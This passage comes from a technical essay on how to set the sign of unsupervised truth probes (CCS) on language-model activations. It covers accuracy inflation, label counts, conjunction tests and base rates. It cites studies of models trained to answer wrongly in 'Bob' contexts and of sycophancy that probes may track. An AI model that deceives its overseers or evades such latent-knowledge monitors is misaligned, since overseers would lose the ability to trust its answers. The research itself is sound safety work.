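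Real activations don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but the results of two of Roger's other experiments are consistent with this explanation. In the first, he computed the direction that joins the average activation of the true texts to that of the false ones, and removed it from all the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and supervised training then fell to about 50%. In the second, he removed only the direction that CCS had found, and accuracy on UnifiedQA dropped from 92% to 91%. He repeated this until he had 20 mutually perpendicular directions, and the average accuracy declined only slightly. Many directions therefore contain part of the difference between true and false, and a random direction is likely to as well.

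Random directions are a fair baseline for a trained CCS probe because they use the same activations, mean-centring and method of choosing the sign, and lack only the training. Comparing the probe with 50% attributes to training whatever the activations and test labels contributed. Roger recommends that future work always compare with random probes. One of the original CCS authors agreed in a reply beneath the post, but objected to the description of the gain from training as "not by a huge margin". In the settings most favourable to random directions, the plots seemed to show accuracy rising from 75% to 95%, which removes four-fifths of the errors.

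In the same reply, the author doubted that random directions would do so well for most models and datasets, remembering an earlier test, in one narrow setting, where random directions had scored close to 50%. That result is compatible with the formula, since r can take any value. Each experiment therefore needs its own random baseline, and Roger's 75% should not be subtracted from the original average of 71.2%, which includes harder datasets and more models.

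Canavan and colleagues included random probes in their comparisons and also gave them whichever sign scored better on the test. They did the same for supervised probes trained on examples from only one class, to make them comparable with the random ones. CCS still has a small advantage, because the random probes used the layer that was best for CCS. Choosing the best layer for random directions separately, or choosing a layer for every method in advance, would remove this advantage. The comparison should also average over many random draws, since a single direction may be nearly perpendicular to m.

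### A new sign for every dataset

Choosing the sign by the better test score raises the score on a single test set. The effect is more serious when a researcher tests one probe on several datasets and chooses the sign separately for each one.

Suppose that a probe with a fixed sign has an accuracy of 0.8 on five datasets and 0.2 on the other five. Its mean accuracy is 0.5, and reversing its sign leaves the mean unchanged. Someone who used it on questions from all ten datasets would do no better than guessing. Choosing the better-scoring sign for each dataset turns every 0.2 into 0.8, so the reported mean is 0.8.

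If A_d is the accuracy on dataset d with one fixed sign, the two ways of computing the mean are

new sign for each dataset: 0.5 + average of |A_d − 0.5|

one sign for all datasets: 0.5 + |average of (A_d − 0.5)|

They are equal only if all the accuracies fall on the same side of 0.5. Otherwise the per-dataset figure is higher. For ten datasets on which the probe is either 80% right or 80% wrong:

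| Datasets with the sign reversed | New sign for each | One sign for all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A reader can't distinguish the four cases using the middle column. A larger test set wouldn't help, and neither would a comparison with random directions, which would also get a new sign for each dataset.

Choosing the sign by test score matters for one of the best-known claims about CCS. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each of their ten datasets and tested it on all the others. They wanted to rule out that CCS picks up something peculiar to a dataset, such as which of two labels is more often correct. In most cases, a probe from another dataset did about as well as one trained on the test dataset. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews had a slightly higher average accuracy than probes trained on the test dataset,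 71.8% compared with 71.2%. They concluded that models may have a "task-agnostic" representation of what is true and that CCS may approximately find it.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" states the best-of-two rule for "a given test set" and gives no separate rule for the transfer experiments. Under a literal reading, the sign of a trained probe is chosen again for each dataset. A probe that sorts product reviews correctly and gets nearly every entailment question backwards would then score high on both. The signs may have agreed in every case, but accuracies computed this way can't show whether they did.

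The results still show that an axis found on product reviews also separates the answers to quite different questions, which would be unlikely if CCS had only learned a quirk of product reviews. But in a task-agnostic representation of truth, the same end of the axis should also mean true in every task. If true answers sat at one end for reviews and at the other for entailment, the axis would represent some combination of truth and task.

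Training a single probe on all the datasets at once doesn't close the gap. Burns and colleagues got 71.5% this way. Roger also found a joint probe not much less accurate than separate ones, and took this as evidence that one probe can classify texts as true or false across datasets. A joint probe has one set of weights, but its sign can still differ between datasets. By Farquhar and colleagues' lemma, reversing all the answers for one dataset leaves the symmetrised loss unchanged, so training doesn't penalise a probe for having "true" at one end for film reviews and at the other end for news topics, if the activations happen to be arranged like that.

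Testing whether a probe's sign carries over to other datasets would take little extra work, because Burns and colleagues had labels for all ten datasets. One can choose each probe's sign on the dataset it was trained on and keep it fixed for the others. An accuracy of 0.2 on another dataset would then stay at 0.2 instead of being flipped to 0.8, and would reveal a reversal. Burns and colleagues also report how well supervised probes transfer. These probes get a sign from their training labels, and if they keep it, an accuracy well below 0.5 also indicates a reversal.

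The same problem can arise within a dataset. Burns and colleagues reported how much accuracy varied between different phrasings of the same questions. If a researcher chooses the sign separately for each phrasing, the probe's direction can reverse whenever the wording changes and the probe can still appear stable. How much the results show therefore depends on the largest set of questions over which the sign stayed fixed.

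### Accuracy can pick the wrong sign on unbalanced data

The orientation with the higher accuracy can be the wrong one when one answer is much more common than the other. Neither answer was much more common in the original experiments.

Suppose a probe whose high end means true is tested on 90 true claims and 10 false ones. It accepts 36 of the true claims (40%) and rejects all 10 false ones, so its accuracy is 0.46. Reversing it raises the accuracy to 0.54, which is the number used in best-of-two scoring. But the reversed probe accepts all 10 false claims and rejects the 36 true claims that the original accepted.

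Balanced accuracy avoids this mistake by averaging the success rates for the two classes. The original probe correctly classifies 40% of the true claims and 100% of the false ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.70. The reversed probe gets 0.30, so choosing the higher score keeps the original sign.

Mean-centring can easily produce such a cautious probe. In the made-up example from the first section, true and false "Yes" texts sit at 11 and 9. If 90% of the "Yes" texts are true, their average is 10.8, and subtracting it leaves the true ones at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8. With some random variation around these values, nearly half of the true texts fall below zero and the probe rejects them. It may reject more than half if a few true texts with very high values raise the average. The axis still separates the two classes as well as before, but the cut-off is now in the middle of the true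 texts.

Accuracy can also make a useless probe look better than a useful one. A probe that rejects every claim has an accuracy of 0.10 on these 100 claims, which best-of-two scoring turns into 0.90, well above the useful probe's score. The balanced accuracy of the probe that rejects everything is 0.50 in either orientation.

AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, which makes it a sensible choice for Canavan and colleagues, who compute the averages for mean-centring from training sets that may contain no malicious commands. In the example with 100 claims, the 36 accepted true claims all score above the 10 false ones. If the other 54 are mixed with the false ones at random, the AUROC is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the original sign is kept. But if those 54 all scored below the false claims, the AUROC would be 0.40, and this method would reverse the probe as well.

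Taking the better of two AUROCs also inflates the score of a guess. With n₁ true items and n₀ false ones, random scores give an AUROC with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)),

and the average bonus is again about 0.8 times that. For 50 true and 50 false items, a guess averages 0.55. For 90 and 10 it averages 0.58, although the total is the same. The size of the rarer class matters most, and in tests for rare failures that class may have only a handful of members.

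### When the better score is a fair measure

For many purposes, best-of-two scoring is reasonable. The author who replied to Roger regards CCS as a clustering method, which should be judged mainly by whether it sorts the questions into accurate groups. Comparing two groups with known labels means trying both ways of matching groups to labels and taking the better one. Someone who wants to know whether a model's activations contain the information needed to answer the questions can also reasonably ignore the sign, because an accuracy of 10% on 400 balanced questions shows that the information is there as clearly as 90% does.

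On a single large test set, using the labels to choose the sign helps only a little. The labels supply one bit, whereas a supervised probe uses them to set all its weights. One bit could not turn guesses into a 95% score on 400 questions. If the same sign worked for every dataset and phrasing, a researcher would need this bit only once.

The same reply also argues that the line between training and test data matters less for a method without labels, because people could always include the difficult questions they want answered in the training data. This is a good answer to some criticisms. For example, *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, a list of problems in the original code, objects that the program normalises the activations before separating training from test questions, which could cause overfitting. Normalising needs only the activations of the test questions, which would be available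 even for questions that nobody can answer. But choosing the sign by the better test score requires the answers, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

A best-of-two score therefore measures only the axis. A score of 80% can fairly be described as "The two answers lie at opposite ends of this axis for 80% of the questions." "The probe answers 80% of the questions correctly" is a stronger claim, because whoever uses the probe must already know which end means true. If a probe is meant to be used without test labels, one has to choose the sign in some other way, for example with separate labelled questions, and count any mistakes in that choice as errors of the probe.

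Readers can interpret the score as a measure of the axis only if the paper states that it chose the sign using test labels, and whether it did so once for all the data or separately for each dataset, phrasing or training run. If test scores also determined the layer, the paper has to state the same for that choice. The number of test items in each class shows how much of the score could be luck, and if the classes are unbalanced, the paper should report balanced accuracy or AUROC. Scoring random directions under the same rules shows how much the training added.

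When there are several datasets, the paper should also give the accuracy on each under one fixed sign, leaving values below 0.5 as they are. From accuracies of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9, readers can calculate the best-of-two average of 0.8 and see that the third dataset came out reversed. They can't recover the individual accuracies from the average alone.

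## Choosing the sign with a few labelled examples

Anyone who uses a probe on questions without known answers has to choose its sign before there is any test score. A few labelled questions can settle the sign, provided it isn't changed afterwards.

The researcher takes m questions with known answers from outside the test set, runs the trained probe on them, and counts the correct answers when high values are read as true. If the count is above m/2, the probe stays as it is. If it is below m/2, the researcher negates the weights and the bias. The researcher then saves the sign with the probe, uses it for every test question, and reports the resulting accuracy unchanged, even if it is only 30%.

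Mean-centring the labelled activations requires the averages from the training data, not their own. With a single labelled question, each activation is its own average, so subtracting that average leaves only zeros. Each question counts as only one vote because p̃ already combines both texts of the pair, and five phrasings of one question provide much less evidence about the sign than five different questions. An odd number of labels makes sense because, if a coin toss breaks ties, six labels are exactly as reliable as five.

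A new training run can end at the opposite pole, so it needs a new count, but the same labelled questions will do.

### How many labels it takes

Let q be the probe's accuracy in its right orientation. The sign comes out wrong if fewer than half of the m labelled questions agree with that orientation. For odd m and independent questions, the chance of this is

e = Σ C(m, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k below m/2,

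where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of m. The examples in the table are average accuracies that Schouten and Bloem measured on Llama-2-7b with activations from the answer token.

| q | Example | Wrong sign with 1 label | 5 labels | 15 labels | Labels needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | cities | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.87 | IMDB film reviews | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% | 3 |
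| 0.71 | SNLI | 29% | 15% | 4% | 15 |
| 0.59 | COPA | 41% | 33% | 24% | about 80 |
| 0.55 | (none) | 45% | 41% | 35% | about 270 |
| 0.54 | RTE | 46% | 43% | 38% | about 420 |

For accuracies near 50%, a good approximation for the last column is

m ≈ q(1 − q) × (1.645 / (q − 0.5))².

Halving the distance between a probe's accuracy and 50% roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to choose its sign. Although the sign is only one bit, a few labels are enough to determine it only when the axis already separates true statements from false ones well.

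Accuracy varied widely between runs. On SNLI, the mean over the 30 starting points was 71%, the median was 86%, and the worst run was at 49%. Five labels would give the median probe the right sign about 98% of the time. The worst probe is 51% accurate in its better orientation and would need nearly 7,000 labels. A researcher doesn't know q in advance, so they can't tell whether 15 labels will be more than enough for a given run or almost useless.

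A mistake also costs less on a poor axis. The wrong sign turns an accuracy of q into 1 − q, so the expected accuracy after choosing with m labels is

q − (2q − 1)e.

For q = 0.71, someone who uses the probe would get an average accuracy of about 59% if they choose the sign with one label, 65% with five and 69% with fifteen. For q = 0.55, they would average 51.5% with fifteen labels, whereas the reported accuracy would be 55% if the sign were chosen by test score.

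### What existing programs do with the labels

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, use a procedure close to the one above. They trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" does. In the addition task, for example, the first digit of Bob's answers is one too high. They describe negating a label-free probe's weights if it "achieves less than 0.5 AUROC on a labeled validation set". The labelled questions always come from the same source as the training questions, and the probe keeps its sign when they apply it to other prompts.

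Mallen and colleagues choose the sign of a random direction the same way, using Alice's easy questions, so the resulting probe can score below 0.5 on Bob's hard ones. This is a fairer baseline than a random probe whose sign is chosen using the test answers.

A footnote adds that the program actually used Platt scaling for CCS, which is a way to turn scores into probabilities. It takes the probe's raw score z and fits a scale s and an offset t on labelled examples, so that

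p = σ(s·z + t)

matches the labels as closely as possible. If the fitted s is negative, the probe has been the wrong way round and the fit reverses it. Mallen and colleagues call this nearly equivalent to their AUROC rule, but note that it "occasionally leads to a different choice of sign".

Platt scaling can disagree with AUROC about the sign because it compares average scores. Starting from s = 0, with t set to the best constant, raising s slightly improves the fit exactly when the true examples have a higher average score than the false ones. Because the fitting loss is convex, the best s has the same sign as the small change that improves the fit. Suppose four true statements score 2, 2, 2 and −10, while four false ones all score 0. The AUROC is 0.75, which favours keeping the sign. But the true statements average −1, below the false statements' average of 0, so Platt scaling reverses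 the probe because of one extreme score. With only a handful of labels, it is worth checking the individual scores before trusting either rule.

Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for label-free probing, describe their improved version of CCS as using "learnable Platt scaling parameters to avoid the problem of sign ambiguity". The scale s can only do this if it is fitted to labels, because under the CCS loss s and −s would do equally well, for the same reason that θ and −θ do. Platt scaling also uses more than one bit of information from the labels, since its offset moves the cut-off between "Yes" and "No". That can help when mean-centring has put the cut-off in the wrong place, but the resulting accuracy is no longer that of a label-free probe with a chosen sign.

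VINC-S, the alternative to CCS that EleutherAI developed, can use labels while it searches for the axis and still ends up without a sign. It looks for a direction w along which scores vary a lot, a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and paraphrases get similar ones. An optional supervised term rewards a large gap between the average activation of the true examples, x̄_T, and that of the false ones, x̄_F. Up to a constant, this term is

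(w·(x̄_T − x̄_F))².

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout doesn't change the squared term, and neither does replacing w with −w. Because the term is squared, a computer can find the best w directly as an eigenvector, but it then needs the labels a second time to choose the sign of w.

EleutherAI's post gives two rules for that second step. For the simpler method based on the first principal component, it recommends the orientation that "maximizes accuracy on the training set". In the VINC-S experiments, the sign came from the AUROC on labelled examples. Training questions are a reasonable choice for an axis found without labels, because their answers did not influence it. Once a supervised term has shaped the axis, a high score on the same labels is weaker evidence, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a direction can separate a few dozen training examples perfectly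 but still fail on new ones.

The extra term made little difference. On hard questions in Bob's contexts, averaged over all layers, VINC-S reached an AUROC of 0.648 with its best settings, while the difference between the two averages, used alone as the probe, reached 0.63. This difference, x̄_T − x̄_F, points from false to true, so a researcher who already has labels could orient any other probe by requiring its dot product with this direction to be positive. This method makes the same comparison of averages as Platt scaling and is equally sensitive to outliers.

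### Breaking the symmetry during training

The labels can also enter the training itself, so that the two poles no longer have equal loss. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = CCS loss on the target questions + λ × supervised loss on easy labelled statements.

Here λ is the weight. The target questions have no labels. The easy statements come from a dataset about which of two numbers is larger, and the supervised loss penalises the probe for giving a low probability to a true statement or a high one to a false statement. Reversing the probe barely changes the unsupervised loss but makes the supervised loss much higher, so the sign of the combined probe doesn't need to be chosen separately.

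A small λ makes the right pole better without guaranteeing that training reaches it. In a simplified case, every true text has a raw score of z and every false one −z, in both datasets. The CCS loss is then σ(−|z|)² and the supervised loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For negative z, which is the wrong pole, the slope of the sum is

(1 − σ(z)) (2σ(z)² − λ).

If λ is at least 0.5, this is never positive, and training moves steadily towards the correct pole. With λ = 0.1, a run that starts far on the wrong side gets stuck where σ(z) = √0.05, or about 0.22. True texts then get a probability of 0.22 and false ones 0.78. In real training, θ can rotate out of such a position, so 0.5 is not a recommended setting. Restarting is still sensible. The total loss is 0.20 in the stuck run but approaches zero at the correct pole, so keeping the run with the lowest combined loss picks the correct sign as long as one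 of the runs got there.

Canavan and colleagues tested this combination and their other methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using GSM8K maths problems. Each prompt contained a question, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. In the version with added sycophancy, the prompt also said that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random.

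The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues found that their attempts to combine labelled and unlabelled data sometimes did better than the alternatives but did not reliably solve the problem.

A likely reason is that the labels constrain the probe only along directions in which the labelled data vary. The statements about numbers don't mention a professor. If the activations for these statements hardly differ along the direction that encodes his opinion, the size and sign of θ's component along that direction barely affect the supervised loss. But a component along it lowers the CCS loss, because the professor agrees with exactly one of the two answers. The trained probe could therefore have the right sign on every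 statement about numbers and still match the professor's opinion on the maths problems.

Canavan and colleagues also used the easy statements to weight the members of an ensemble. They applied a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 to each probe's AUROC on the easy data minus 0.5, which makes the weight proportional to e raised to ten times that difference. A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 gets about 20 times the weight of one at 0.5, and about 400 times the weight of one at 0.2. The formula effectively discards the probe at 0.2, although it is as informative as the one at 0.8 and only needs its sign flipped. Since the signs of principal components are arbitrary, a simple improvement would be to flip every probe below 0.5 before computing the weights.

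### Which questions to label

Questions from the target task are the safest source of labels, but they may be questions nobody can answer. Easier questions have reliable answers, and the probe is often more accurate on them, so fewer labels are needed. If a probe is 90% accurate on easy questions and 55% accurate on the target task, three easy labels give the wrong sign less than 3% of the time, whereas it would take around 270 labels from the target task to reduce that risk to 5%. Using easy labels works only if the same end of the probe means true in both tasks. If there is a 10% chance that it doesn't, the overall risk of choosing the wrong sign stays near 10% however many easy labels one collects.

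The labelled questions should also include both "Yes" and "No" answers. Suppose a probe still detects the final word and answers "Yes" to every question. If the correct answer to every labelled question is "Yes", the vote on the probe's sign will be unanimous. If the correct answers are split equally, the vote will be tied, as it should be, because neither sign makes this probe track truth.

A sensible definition of "easy" can accidentally produce a set in which every example has the same answer. Mallen and colleagues used a task that asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants. They ranked the cities from largest to smallest, assuming that models have learned more about large ones, and all the cities in the easiest quarter were above the limit. AUROC can't be computed when only one answer is present, so they had to leave the task out of the comparisons that used easy questions.

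Even a balanced set can't determine the sign if truth coincides with something else on every item. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) analyses a game in which the prescribed answer is true on "ally" trials and false on "rival" trials. On ally trials, labels for truth and labels for the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe that fits them perfectly could be tracking either one. The two readings rank the rival trials in opposite orders. A 15 to 0 vote on ally trials may therefore pick out the pole for "prescribed" rather than the pole for "true". More ally labels would make the vote look more convincing without resolving the ambiguity, but a few labelled rival trials, counted separately, would show which one the probe tracks.

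Mistakes in the labels do less harm here than in ordinary supervised training. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, agreement with the right orientation falls from 71% to about 67%, and the number of labels needed rises from 15 to a little over 20. Wrong labels may shift the axis a supervised probe learns, but here they affect only the choice of sign, and only if they change the majority. The method therefore keeps much of the benefit of avoiding human labels, unless people are systematically wrong about the questions chosen for the vote.

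### When the vote is close

If both signs were equally likely at the start and q is known, the odds in favour of the winning orientation are

(q / (1 − q))ᵈ,

where d is its lead in votes. The total number of votes doesn't appear in the formula. With q = 0.71, a result of 8 to 7 is therefore worth no more than a single label. In practice q is unknown, and it is worth even less, because such a close result is also a reason to think that q is lower.

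One response is to keep labelling until one orientation leads by a fixed number of votes. At q = 0.71, waiting for a lead of four takes nine labels on average and gives the wrong sign less than 3% of the time, which is better than a fixed set of 15. But at q = 0.55, the same rule is wrong 31% of the time. The lead alone is therefore not enough to trust the sign, and needing many labels to reach it should count as a warning.

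Choosing between two signs is easier than showing that the axis is related to the answers at all. With 15 labels, random guessing produces a split of 12 to 3 or wider, in either direction, only 3.5% of the time, so such a split is decent evidence that the axis is related to the answers. But a probe with a true accuracy of 71% gets at least 12 of the 15 right only about a third of the time. Fifteen labels are therefore usually enough to choose the right sign for such a probe, but usually too few to show that it beats chance.

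If the vote stays near half after a hundred or so labels, the next step is to split the votes by phrasing, topic or source rather than collect more. A 25 to 25 tie may consist of 25 votes for one sign on one kind of question and 25 for the opposite sign on another. In that case the axis is informative, but no single sign fits both kinds. If the votes are mixed within every group, the axis probably tracks something other than truth.

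Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show how much accuracy can be gained by correcting the axis. They repeated the experiment with random words at the end of film reviews on Mistral-7B. CCS probes averaged 53% accuracy, while a supervised probe reached 94% on the same activations. The CCS probes instead predicted the random word very well.

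Their remedy is to average the two activations of each pair, which mostly cancels the difference between the true and the false text, and to cluster pairs with similar averages. They then mean-centre and rescale the x+ and x− activations within each cluster separately. This removes much of the random word's effect before training, and average accuracy rose to 77%. By the binomial formula, a probe with 53% accuracy needs about 750 labels to keep the risk of choosing the wrong sign at 5%, while a probe with 77% accuracy needs nine.

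The lower-ranked candidates may also include a better axis. On COPA, where the strongest contrast was between pleasant and unpleasant answers, Schouten and Bloem found that the second eigenvector predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Using labels to choose among many candidates takes more than one bit of information from them, so the chosen axis needs a fresh set of labelled questions to confirm its sign. If no candidate is clearly best, the probe should be left unsigned and not used to answer questions.

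## Choosing the sign without labels

Without trustworthy labels, a researcher can still choose a sign using any fact that would change if "true" and "false" were swapped. Burns and colleagues describe one in an appendix. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" then gives a false sentence, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group where the probe puts the "and" sentence is therefore the false group.

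Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in group 1 and "22+59=237" in group 2, and we don't know which group means true. If the two statements have opposite truth values, then "Cats are mammals and 22+59=237" is false, whichever one is true. So if the probe puts this combined sentence in group 2, group 2 means false and group 1 means true. "Cats are mammals or 22+59=237" should then land in group 1, which gives a second check.

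Burns and colleagues propose this only "in principle", provided the model can handle conjunctions, and they report no results for it. Fry and colleagues mention the idea but score their probes with the true labels. At least one group has tried it: Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, but they don't report in the abstract how often this gave the right sign.

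### Why "and" works when "not" doesn't

CCS relies on negation, and negation treats true and false alike. "Not" turns true into false and false into true, and after swapping the two words this rule still reads the same. The rule for "and" does change:

| A | B | A and B | A, swapped | B, swapped | Result, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | false |
| true | false | false | false | true | true |
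| false | true | false | true | false | true |
| false | false | false | true | true | true |

The three columns on the right are the table for "or". Logicians call this De Morgan duality. Someone who reads the probe backwards will see "and" sentences behave like "or" sentences, which reveals the mistake.

Only the two middle rows help choose the sign, because "and" and "or" give the same result when A and B are both true or both false. Pairs from the same group can still serve as a control. Whichever sign is right, the conjunction of two statements from the same group should also land in that group. If it often doesn't, the probe doesn't classify compound sentences reliably, and its results on the mixed pairs can't be used to choose the sign.

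Some ways of combining statements leave the symmetry intact. "At least two of these three statements are true" is like "not" in this respect, because reversing the truth values of all three statements always reverses the truth value of the whole sentence. Testing such sentences therefore can't determine the sign, no matter how many are used.

The same argument works with probabilities. Two things can't both be true more often than either of them is, so

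p(A and B) ≤ min(p(A), p(B)).

Write p′ for the flipped probe, which gives 1 − p to everything. Then

p′(A and B) = 1 − p(A and B) ≥ 1 − min(p(A), p(B)) = max(p′(A), p′(B)).

If the correctly oriented probe gives 0.9 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.15 to "A and B", the flipped probe gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.85. The flipped scores break a rule of probability, because "A and B" can't be more likely than A or than B. With real probes, the score for "A and B" will often fall between the other two, say at 0.4. Both orientations then break the rule, the correct one by 0.2 and the flipped one by 0.5, so the scores are still weak evidence for the correct one.

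The addition rule for probabilities, p(A and B) + p(A or B) = p(A) + p(B), can't determine the sign either, because if a probe satisfies it, so does the flipped probe.

### What the conjunction test needs

Compound sentences are longer than the ones the probe was trained on, and that alone could shift all of their activations towards one end. A researcher who centres them with the averages from the simple sentences might mistake this shift for the probe's answer. Centring them with their own averages can be worse. If every compound joins a true statement and a false one with "and", the right answer is always "No", so subtracting the averages removes the difference the test is meant to detect.

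A safer version compares compound sentences only with each other. The researcher makes some conjunctions from two group 1 statements, some from two group 2 statements, and some from one of each, then averages the scores for each kind. If the mixed conjunctions score like those made only from group 2, then group 2 contains the false statements. Any shift that affects all the compounds equally cancels out in the comparison.

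Mistakes in the original grouping do little harm. Suppose the probe is right with probability q on each statement, its errors are independent, and true and false statements are equally common. Both parts of a mixed pair are then true, making their conjunction true, with probability q(1 − q), or about a fifth of the time at the original average accuracy of 71%. Joining a statement with its own negation ("Cats are mammals and cats are not mammals") removes this error, but contradictions are rare in ordinary text, so the probe may respond to how unusual they are.

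Test sentences are also plentiful, since 200 statements in each group give 40,000 mixed pairs. The risk is a systematic error, where the probe puts most mixed conjunctions at the wrong pole. Testing more of them would then only make the wrong sign look more certain.

To determine the sign, the test also assumes that the model represents "and" with its usual English meaning. If the model swapped the meanings of "and" and "or", the test would pick the wrong pole every time, and by De Morgan duality the pattern of groups would not reveal the error. This is a mild assumption for a model trained on a vast amount of ordinary text. But passing the test doesn't show that the axis represents truth. A professor who asserts A and denies B doesn't assert both, so an axis for "the professor agrees" would also pass, as would an axis for the beliefs of someone who is consistent but wrong.

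### Can probes read compound sentences?

An online write-up, *CCS on compound sentences*, gives some of the evidence the conjunction test needs. It reports how CCS probes trained on single answers to TruthfulQA questions scored on pairs of answers joined by "both … and" or by "or". Each of the three test sets had about 1,600 items, half of them correct.

| Test sentences | Llama 2 70B, CCS | Llama 2 70B, random | Llama 3 70B, CCS | Llama 3 70B, random |
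|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| "Both A and B" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| "A or B" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

The probes lost almost no accuracy on conjunctions but did much worse on disjunctions. Supervised probes reached about 97% on both, so the activations contained the information. The author suspects that "or" causes trouble because it has two meanings, one of which excludes the case where both statements are true. That ambiguity shouldn't matter for choosing the sign, because both meanings give the same answer when one statement is true and the other is false.

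These numbers don't show whether the probes kept the same sign across test sets. The random probes' averages are too high for randomly chosen signs, so the CCS probes were most likely also scored with whichever sign gave the higher accuracy. If that sign was chosen separately for each test set, a probe that reversed completely between single answers and conjunctions would still score 75%, even though the conjunction test would fail on it.

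*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more reassuring on this point because its probes were supervised and got their sign from the training labels. Trained on simple factual statements with Llama 3.1 8B, they generalised to both conjunctions and disjunctions. They did better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for statements about animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Both experiments therefore favour "and" over "or" for choosing a sign. A CCS axis may still behave differently from a supervised one. Anyone with labels could easily test this directly by using conjunctions to choose the sign of a CCS probe and counting how often it matches the sign from the labels.

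### Putting "and" into the training loss

Conjunctions could also enter the training itself. *CCS on compound sentences* proposes, but does not test, the extra penalty

(p(A and B) − p(A) p(B))²

and a matching one for "or". Suppose a probe satisfies this rule perfectly, with p(A) = a and p(B) = b. The flipped probe then has a penalty of (a + b − 2ab)². This is 0.55 for a mixed pair with a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, but only 0.03 when both are 0.9. As in the truth table, it is the mixed pairs that distinguish the poles.

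The new term would also penalise a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, because 0.5 differs from 0.5 × 0.5, giving a penalty of 0.0625 per conjunction. In an online comment, Burns first doubted that conjunctions and disjunctions could replace the confidence loss in this way, then added that he thought it had "a reasonable chance of working". But multiplying the two probabilities is correct only for unrelated statements. For a statement and its negation, each at 0.5, the product is 0.25, although they can't both be true. This error disappears as the probabilities approach 0 and 1.

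### A known base rate

Sometimes the researcher doesn't know any of the answers but knows which answer is more common. For example, most computer commands are harmless, and in a multiple-choice test with four options and one right answer, the answer to "Is this option right?" is "No" three times out of four. If the probe puts 90% of such questions in one group, that group should get the more common answer.

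This works only because mean-centring doesn't completely hide the imbalance. In the made-up example from the first section, a final "Yes" puts a text at +10, and being true or false adds or subtracts 1. Let f be the fraction of questions whose answer is "Yes". The "Yes" texts then average

10 + f − (1 − f) = 9 + 2f.

Subtracting this average moves the true ones from 11 to 2(1 − f) and the false ones from 9 to −2f. The "No" texts end up at the mirror-image positions.

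| Answer is "Yes" | True "Yes" texts | False "Yes" texts | Remaining variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 75% | +0.5 | −1.5 | 0.75 |
| 90% | +0.2 | −1.8 | 0.36 |
| 99% | +0.02 | −1.98 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 |

When f is 90%, a large group of questions lies just on one side of zero and a small group lies far out on the other. At 50%, the two groups are symmetric and give no information about the sign. At 100%, subtracting the average removes everything that truth contributed, so the probe has nothing to find. The last column is 4f(1 − f), the variance along the truth axis that training has to work with. This variance shrinks as the dataset becomes more lopsided, so the same imbalance that helps identify the sign makes the axis harder to find.

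Counting questions on each side is also fragile, because at 90% the common answer sits so close to the cut-off. The average of the cubed scores holds up better, because cubing gives most weight to the few questions far from zero, and variation that is symmetric and unrelated to the answer doesn't change the average. For the "Yes" texts, it equals

8f(1 − f)(1 − 2f),

which is −0.58 at 90%. A negative value means that the long tail, and with it the rarer answer, is at the low end. The value is largest in size at about 79%, and zero at both 50% and 100%.

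A base rate is still human knowledge about the answers, and it can be wrong. Someone who assumes that 90% of a batch of commands are harmless will choose the wrong sign if most of them are malicious. The long tail could also come from some other feature that is rare in the data, and the rule would then choose a sign for an axis unrelated to truth.

Real activations don't follow the simple model exactly. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in a training set of GSM8K maths problems from 0% to 100%. By the derivation above, CCS and the first principal component should do equally badly at the two extremes. They did much worse with only correct solutions than with a balanced set, but as well or better with only incorrect ones, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

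One possible explanation is that mean-centring removes the average position on the truth axis but not the spread around it. When a small model checks solutions without writing out its reasoning, some wrong solutions will look obviously wrong to it and others plausible. If its internal assessments vary more for wrong solutions than for right ones, a set of wrong solutions leaves more variation along the axis for the probe to detect. Comparing the two spreads along a supervised probe's direction would test this. The results don't show whether a base rate gives the right sign, because the probes' signs came from the test labels.

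Canavan and colleagues also suggest correcting lopsided data by getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own prompted answers, and resampling the training set until it looks balanced. They warn that a prominent feature other than truth, or questions without a definite answer, could mislead the weak classifier too. After balancing, the base rate can no longer be used to choose the sign, but the rough labels could be used instead.

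### Agreement with the model's own answers

A model that can answer questions in words already uses "Yes" with a fixed meaning, so its answers can help choose the probe's sign. The researcher can ask it the same unlabelled questions, compare its answers with the probe's, and reverse the probe if they agree on fewer than half.

Let a be the accuracy of the model's answers and q that of the probe in its right orientation. If their errors are independent and the two answers are equally common, they agree on a fraction

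aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) = 0.5 + 2(a − 0.5)(q − 0.5)

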